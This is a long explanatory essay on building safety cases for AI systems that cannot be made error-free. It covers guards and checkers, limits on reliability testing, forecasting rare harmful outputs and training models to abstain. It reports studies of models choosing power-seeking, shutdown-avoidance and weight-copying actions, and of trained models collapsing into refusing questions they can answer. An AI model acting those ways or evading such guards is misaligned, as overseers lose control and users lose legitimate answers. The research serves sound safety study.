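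Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They hope that companies could use earlier systems, under careful conditions, to do the research that makes later ones safe. They suggest having the system generate many candidate actions and checking them before it takes one, which would lower the error rate but not fully restore claim 4. They also hope that human judges miss trivial errors more often than serious ones. If so, the errors left after training would be mostly harmless, but the company would have to test this conjecture.

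### Guards around a component that nobody trusts

Engineers in older industries also build safe systems from parts they cannot fully trust. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply those engineers' methods to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands how a learned model works internally well enough to show it is free of serious faults. Their safety case therefore assumes as little as possible about the model's behaviour and relies on guards, simpler systems that check what the model does and step in when necessary.

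Nuclear power stations typically have three layers of this kind. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes if conditions start to leave the safe range. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers can verify most thoroughly. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the other two layers make them rare.

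As a final check, the pension fund can use a conventional program to compare every date with its payments database and block answers that don't match. The claim about wrong dates then depends on the program and the database, so even a high error floor for the model would not refute it. A second AI model could review answers first, so that the program has fewer to block.

A guard like this needs its own reliable information about the world. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. But a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and if it gets this from the car's own AI, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. Bloomfield and Rushby have the same concern about safeguards inside a language model, since these depend on the model's own interpretation of a request.

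Using a different AI for the guard helps, but it is hard to know how much. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no feasible test could confirm this independence, and that some situations are hard for every system. They would use varied AI checks mainly to reduce the load on a conventional guard. They also suggest limiting the situations in which the system operates, or using a different guard for each situation, because a simple guard is easier to build for a narrow task.

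The research agent's sealed datacentre is a conventional safeguard against escape. But no conventional program can tell whether a new research result is true, so people and versions of the same model have to check for false results.

Rare failures also limit what a developer can learn from experience. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the engineer Philip Koopman, a system with 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, fails about once in a million uses. So does a system with 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the developer will have seen almost all of the 100 faults but only about 1% of the 100,000. Retraining on each observed failure would therefore fix most of the faults in the first system but very few in the second.

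### From errors to harms

The value of layered checks depends on which errors they catch. Suppose a chatbot gives N answers a day, a share r of them are wrong, a checker catches a share c of the errors, and a share h of uncaught errors cause harm. Then

harms per day = N · r · (1 − c) · h.

If a company's model gives a million answers a day and 2% are wrong, it makes 20,000 errors a day. A checker that catches 95% of them misses 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 of those does harm, that is one harm a day. Even if the model's error rate can't go below 2%, the company can still improve the checker or make uncaught errors less likely to do harm. To reduce the rate to one harm every 100 days, it would need to catch 99.95% of errors, or ensure that only 1 in 100,000 uncaught errors does harm.

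Suppose the checker is another model trained on the same text. It lacks the same facts, so it cannot recognise a wrong answer about them. If 47% of all errors come from these shared gaps, and the checker catches none of them but 95% of the rest, it catches only half of the total. That leaves 10,000 errors and ten harms a day, although the chatbot's own error rate has not changed.

The checker could instead block every answer it cannot confirm, but it would block correct answers too. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would block 9,800 correct answers a day.

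A second checker that also catches 95% of errors would reduce one harm a day to one every 20 days if its misses were independent of the first checker's. If it missed exactly the same errors, it would make no difference. The company has to test the checkers together, on errors that the chatbot makes in real use, to find out how much the second one helps. Errors that engineers invent for the test may be easier to catch, because engineers will tend to choose facts that the checkers get right.

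## The view that testing is the tighter limit

A company that wants to tolerate a known error rate first has to measure it. Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago, when they wanted failure rates too low for any feasible test to confirm. If language models are similar, an error floor will seldom determine whether a safety case succeeds, because the lowest error rate the developer can demonstrate will be well above the floor.

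### A billion hours without a failure

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) collects some of these requirements. Critical equipment in civil aircraft was supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a target that reflects a social choice about risk. One processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. Littlewood and Strigini call such levels ultra-high and doubt that anyone can show that complex software reaches them. The aviation target officially excluded software faults because, according to the industry's software guidance, no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence.

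The best result a test can give is no failures at all. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing. An observer who began with no reason to favour one rate over another should then believe that

P(it runs for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand. To get an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Good reasons to trust the program in advance would help, but nearly all of the observer's confidence would have to come from them. An observer who has only 1,000 hours of testing and wants an even chance of a million hours must already believe, before the test begins, that the chance is roughly even.

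Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a flight-control program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

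Fixing bugs as they appear does not close the gap. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this kind of trend for six programs from an earlier experiment and found that, even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

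Engineers also hoped to write several versions of a program separately and have them vote on the output. Like layered checks, this works best if failures are independent. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli note that testers could run a voting system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and still be wrong about its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

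A chatbot is easier to test than a flight-control system because testers don't have to wait for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli note that their estimate of the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A developer can put years of questions to many copies of a chatbot in a day. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, and about how testers decide whether each output is right, then become more important. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues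 that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### The rule of three

The limit on testing follows from a short calculation. If a model has error rate r, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. So

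(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the model makes one error, the same method gives r ≈ 4.7/n, so the developer needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Time to grade a clean test at one minute per answer |
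|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 50 million hours |

A developer might be able to afford 3 billion answers from a model, but grading them by hand would occupy about 29,000 people for a year. An automatic grader is faster, but its mistakes limit how low an error rate the developer can claim, especially if it shares the model's gaps in knowledge.

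Whether the test or the theorem sets the tighter limit depends on the failure class. Suppose the pension fund tolerates one wrong date in 10,000 and the error floor is one in a million. The floor doesn't rule out meeting that target, but the fund has only 5,000 logged questions. Even a perfect score on them would show only that the error rate is below 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times the floor. For a calibrated model that has to state strangers' birthdays, the floor is 0.18, so the theorem is the tighter limit. Twenty questions would almost certainly be enough to reveal errors.

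### Five hundred acne patients

Utah approved a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

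Suppose the physicians review one decision for each of the 500 patients and find no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate of such errors is below 0.6%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, enough to harm 100 people in a million, the review would have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of finding even one error.

The bound also holds only if the physicians recognise every dangerous error. If they catch only 80%, a review that finds no errors shows a rate below 0.75% instead of 0.6%. If Nolla changed the model after the 300th patient, the first 300 decisions would be evidence about a different system.

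The weekly samples could add to the evidence, but slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with its partners, relaxes certain state rules for twelve months without endorsing the product. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in that time, physicians would have to review nearly 570 further decisions every week and find no errors. Utah also could not apply the result to other uses. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the state added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans at the same time, and these involve different errors.

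The system in the acne pilot can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the damage a wrong choice can do. If the setting is low-stakes, a bound of 0.6% may be good enough for the pilot. The same 500 clean reviews would be very weak evidence that a system was safe if it prescribed drugs that can be fatal in overdose.

### Prior knowledge and clustered failures

The rule of three ignores everything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but an assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible error rate, and few people can defend such detailed beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The calculation then uses whichever detailed beliefs fit this statement and give the safety claim the least support.

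Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the error rate is at most a. The claim is that the rate is at most b, where b is greater than a. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the rate is exactly a with probability θ and just above b otherwise. After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, a = 1/10,000 and b = 1/1,000, the formula gives about 96% after 1,000 clean tests and 99% after 3,000. The rule of three needs 3,000 tests to reach 95%, though its "confidence" describes how often the method is right, not how strongly to believe one claim. The benefit comes entirely from believing something stronger than the claim before testing. If a equals b, the formula gives 90% however many clean tests are run.

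Both methods assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop this assumption. They use a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of passing n tests in a row is then

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

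When λ equals x, test results are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If λ is 0.99, the same system's failures come in runs that average 100, and its chance of passing is about 90%.

Clustered failures can remove most of the value of a test. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that a system fails 1% of the time and a 90% chance that it fails once in a million uses. After 1,000 independent tests with no failures, the chance that the system has the 1% failure rate falls to about 1 in 200,000. If failures at that rate would cluster as above, the chance falls only to 9%.

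In practice, the assessor does not know whether failures cluster. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a degree of confidence in independence and then calculate the worst case. They applied this to a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses related bounds for nuclear protection software and for safety subsystems in autonomous vehicles.

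Independence is a reasonable assumption for the pension chatbot if it starts each conversation from scratch and the fund picks test questions at random from its logs. It is a poor assumption for an agent that carries notes from one task to the next, because one bad note could spoil every later task.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how likely each question was to get a harmful answer. Two questions may both get safe answers even though the chance of a harmful one was 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in a billion for the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They call the probability that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by asking the same question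 many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.

Their method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let p be a query's elicitation probability and define its score as ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

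ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger deployments. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, even if no test has yet produced a harmful answer.

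Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. From 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, how many queries would exceed a set probability, and the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten.

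| Forecast | Typical error of the extreme-value method | Typical error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The typical error for the highest probability is large because some forecasts were far off, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

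Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 or 500 times per query, and counted those that contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The queries for these questions were 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The forecast of how many would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action was typically off by a factor of 11.

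For a safety case, the most important result is that the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Such a forecast is not a 95% upper bound, and a developer would have to add a large margin to make it one. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and this bias grew with the size of the extrapolation. They tested deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Beyond that range the straight line is an assumption, and Butler and Finelli had warned that a model of failures that fits the rates testers can observe may be wrong at rates they can't observe. The forecasts also assume that users will ask the same mix of questions as the testers did, which won't be true of attackers who learn from their failures.

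### Looking for rare outputs more efficiently

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly used one specific sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. It alters a model's internal activity so that the model produces harmful answers more often, samples from this unsafe version, and corrects for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 2 in the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 in the real model. Each time it appears, it counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so the average over many samples is 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. The method could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, and it also worked for hallucination and flattery.

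Angell and colleagues found that checking one answer per request can miss many harmful responses. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. Rewording a request could also change the risk. One request about spreading xenophobia had a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, but a paraphrase with the same meaning had a 45% chance. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the method needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. It also gives an estimate instead of a guaranteed limit, and the estimate can be far too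 low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the real model produces.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a guaranteed bound, but only a lower one, on the probability that a model replies harmfully to a fixed prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a partial reply is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the search can stop there and add that branch's probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm because it counts only the harmful branches the search has found. To guide the search, the method uses a measure of how harmful the model's internal activity looks. If that measure is poor, the bound is weaker but still correct.

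Nazeri and colleagues compute the upper bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. With no harmful samples, its two-sided 95% version gives about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the rule of three because it allows for errors in both directions. In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and let each method generate 1,000 tokens. The lower bound was about 1 in 1.7 million and the upper bound about 1 in 20. From these bounds, a developer who tolerated 1 harmful reply in 10 million to that prompt would know that the model fails, but one who tolerated 1 in 1,000 could not tell whether it passes.

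Unlike an error floor, this lower bound applies to one model and one prompt. To turn it into a rate for a deployment, the developer would also need to know how often users send such prompts. Nazeri and colleagues leave that extension for future work.

### Proof in place of tests

A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including those an attacker chooses, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Some therefore argue that only proof can assure safety when a single failure would be too many. No test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, so a developer who needs that rate has to establish it by reasoning about how the system works. Butler and Finelli agree that statistics cannot confirm such low rates. But they add that no experiment could show whether, at those rates, formal verification (the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification)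 is more effective than running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, so a preference for proof also rests on reasoning that nobody can check by experiment.

Critics reply that verifying a language model is intractable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁰¹ possible 128-token replies. This count does not depend on the number of parameters, so a smaller model would not help. Most of these replies are extremely unlikely, but ignoring them would still leave too many to check. Even if the model always chose between just two equally likely tokens, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ replies, and a proof by enumeration that harm is rare would have to check nearly all of them. Henry Gordon Rice also proved in 1953 that no general method can check whether a program obeys a rule about what it will compute when run, if some programs obey the rule and others break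 it.

These obstacles apply to proofs about the model's own output, but a developer may still be able to prove something about a simpler program around it. For example, the pension fund's date checker might be short enough for engineers to prove that no date reaches a member unless it matches the payments database.

Even then, risk remains in four places:

- **The proof.** It may contain a mistake, as the main theorem about prover-estimator debate once did.
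- **The software.** The program that runs may differ from the one in the proof, for instance after an update.
- **The world.** A clerk may have entered the wrong date in the database.
- **The specification.** If it covers only dates written in figures, the checker could let through "the last Friday in March".

Littlewood and Strigini raised versions of all four. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce mistakes in proofs, but not the mismatch between a formal description and the real world. A bridge engineer can allow for such a mismatch by making the beams stronger than the calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a slightly different input can produce a completely different output. In 1993 they thought proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where it had done so.

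A developer can include these doubts in a calculation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts from the probability that a program has no faults at all, here p₀. If it does have faults, let p be the chance that it fails on each use. Then

P(n uses without failure) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − p)ⁿ.

If careful verification justifies 99% confidence that the date checker is free of faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, however long the fund uses it. No practical amount of testing alone could show that. But if a faulty checker would fail once in 1,000 uses, the remaining 1% chance of a fault makes the expected failure rate 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the aviation target.

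The 99% figure also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no prior knowledge, a method that has succeeded in all n past projects has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. To reach 99%, the fund would need 98 similar programs whose proofs had all held up in use. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

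Testing can reduce the remaining doubt. A fault that causes one failure in 1,000 uses would almost certainly show up in 10,000 independent tests. If no test failed, the chance that the checker has such a fault would drop from 1% to less than one in a million. For a fault that causes one failure in a billion uses, the same tests would leave the chance at almost exactly the 1% that remained after the proof.

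## Do the errors persist after post-training and scaling?

A test result describes one version of a model, and developers keep training better ones. A developer whose model fails its safety case today might therefore argue that this type of failure will soon disappear. Measurements can help check that claim, but an error rate can fall either because the model gets more answers right or because it answers less often.

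Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But in November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for, and got an invented statistical term, the name of an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the models suggested the Production Guild of Great Britain or abstained.

### Fewer errors and fewer answers

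Kalai and colleagues' experiment with a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent, shows how much of a fall in errors comes from answering less. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their results table gives scores instead of error rates, but the error rates follow from it. Accuracy counts only right answers, while the score with a penalty of 1 also subtracts a point for each wrong one. Both scores grade the same responses, so

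error rate = accuracy − score with a penalty of 1.

For Gemini 3 Pro without the check, this is 0.71 − 0.43, or 28%. The model abstained on the remaining questions. Each arrow in the table points from the result without the check to the result with it, and any figure could be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
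| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude, which already abstained often. GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it gave up. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so the check picks out unreliable answers. Gemini avoided 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones it gave up, which is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

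Even with the check, at least 13% of the answers each model gave were wrong. In many of these cases, the model probably gave the same wrong answer twice, which the check can't detect. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so these rates don't predict how the pension chatbot would do on its members' questions. But they show that a simple check doesn't bring the error rate on such facts close to 1 in 100.

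A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models separates a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on the SimpleQA questions, first as written and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
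| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions as written, the newer model made about a quarter as many errors. When both models had to guess, they did almost equally badly. So nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining, and an instruction to always answer brought the errors back. A developer's safety case that relies on the lower error rate also has to show that the deployed model won't be given such instructions.

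Few models in 2025 abstained often enough to score well when scoring penalized errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on the AA-Omniscience index, which applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The others would have scored at least as well by never answering. The count excludes models released since.

### Training a model to abstain

The consistency check requires two answers and a comparison for every question. Reinforcement learning could instead train the model itself to abstain, by sampling many responses and making those that earn more reward more likely.

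In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. They varied the reward for "I don't know".

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite, 2 billion parameters (right / wrong / no answer) | Qwen, 4 billion parameters (right / wrong / no answer) |
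|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3, its errors fell by two-thirds, but its share of right answers fell by almost 20 percentage points. With the same reward, Granite stopped answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

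The two models' starting accuracy may explain the contrast. Qwen would have averaged 0.675 − 0.325 = 0.35 by answering every question, slightly more than the 0.3 for always abstaining. Granite began with 46.8% right and 53.2% wrong, so it would have averaged −0.06 by answering every question. It did better by always abstaining, unless it could tell which questions it was likely to get right.

On open-ended maths problems, Granite had the opposite problem. It initially abstained on only 0.03% of them, so there were almost no abstentions to reward during training, and with an abstention reward of −0.25 the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it answered 26% of the problems wrongly, down from 54%, and 35% correctly, down from 46%.

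Models can also be trained to identify what information a question is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of questions that included unanswerable ones, such as finding x² + y when y is undefined. The model earned 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing, and it lost a point for abstaining on an answerable one. After training, it handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1. Such training could teach the pension chatbot to request the name of a member's scheme. However, the developer must know which training questions are unanswerable, and whether a model can answer a question about a rare fact depends on what it has learned.

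Other post-training can make abstention worse. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes a benchmark on which training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average across two pairs of models. It also describes an experiment in which training on school maths made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the maths problems involved no tools.

### Why training can collapse

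Granite's collapse into silence has a mathematical explanation. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, treat the decision to answer as a switch. The model answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that training adjusts. Let m be the average score for answering a question, compared with zero for abstaining. Training then changes v at a rate of

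p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

Here v₀ is the value of v before training, and β is the strength of a pull back towards the original model, which developers add so that training doesn't change the model too much.

Suppose that answering loses the model points on most of the training questions. Training then lowers v for those questions, and because one network handles every question, v also falls for questions the model can answer. As p approaches zero, so does the factor p(1 − p), which multiplies both the reward for answering well and the pull back to the original model. At p = 0.001, both are about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5, for the same values in the brackets, so training can hardly raise p again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

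Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that the model answered reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, although it still got at least 94% right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A version with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more steps before it recovered. Che and colleagues chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, so the experiments show that collapse can happen but don't measure how common it is.

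They also found that a popular training method can teach a model a different confidence threshold from the one the developer intended. The method samples a group of G responses to each question and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If only one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the reward, so the answer counts as √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Once answers become that rare, a penalty of 9, which should make the model answer only above 90% confidence, in effect trains it to answer above 50%. Developers who based a safety case on the intended threshold would then promise far fewer errors than the training supports.

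The proposed remedy is to have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only after training. In the smaller model, this raised accuracy and the share of questions answered.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep abstention in training but change what training maximises. For each task, their objective is

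(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of a probability drops without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training still pushes hard towards success when the model almost always abstains.

On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. These figures imply that the model abstained on at least 73% of the problems and that at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. Abstaining lost few correct answers because the model could solve so few of the problems.

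A model can become more cautious without succeeding less often. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. Rewarding it for stopping safely raised its success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut its error rate from 17% to 6%. They suggest that learning to stay safe led the model to positions that were easier to finish. With an ordinary training method and the same reward for stopping, the model never hit a mine but also never won. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

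### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model that has learned to abstain may still abstain at the wrong times. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on rules like those Kalai and colleagues propose. When told to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

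With that line in place, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, though it should have risen. Even when Moon's prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models' decisions hardly depended on the threshold. The models responded to how the prompt offered abstention, and barely to the stakes. So a high abstention rate under one prompt is weak evidence that a model will be more careful when errors matter more.

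Moon then trained one of the models on thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which it had not seen in training, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered 17% instead of 31%. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds made its decisions far more consistent, but adding the same instruction still eliminated most of its abstentions.

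A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had the models estimate the probability that each answer was right, corrected these estimates using graded questions, and withheld any answer below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 90%, it let through answers to 4%, and 89% were right. But when Moon developed the correction on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the result at a threshold of 75% was worse than never answering. A fund that relied on such a program would need graded questions from its own members, and new ones whenever the mix of questions changed.

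Larger models may do better. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but all four were still overconfident at high penalties.

### What scaling laws measure

Developers also expect errors to fall as they train larger models on more data. Scaling laws describe how this affects pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Majumdar derives the law

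loss = max(A/N^a, B/D^b) + H(Y|X),

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants. Because the law takes the larger of the two terms, the scarcer resource limits progress. If the term for model size is 0.3 and the term for data is 0.2, more data will not help until the model grows. The better-known Chinchilla law adds the two terms together.

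However large N and D become, the loss can't fall below H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the text that remains once the input is known. This limit includes uncertainty about every choice a writer could make, even between equally good wordings, so it isn't a minimum error rate. If people state a payment date in eight equally common ways, there are three bits of uncertainty about which one comes next, although all eight are correct. Majumdar makes the same point about code. Many programs meet the same specification, so the entropy of the text is above zero even when the reliability ceiling is 1.

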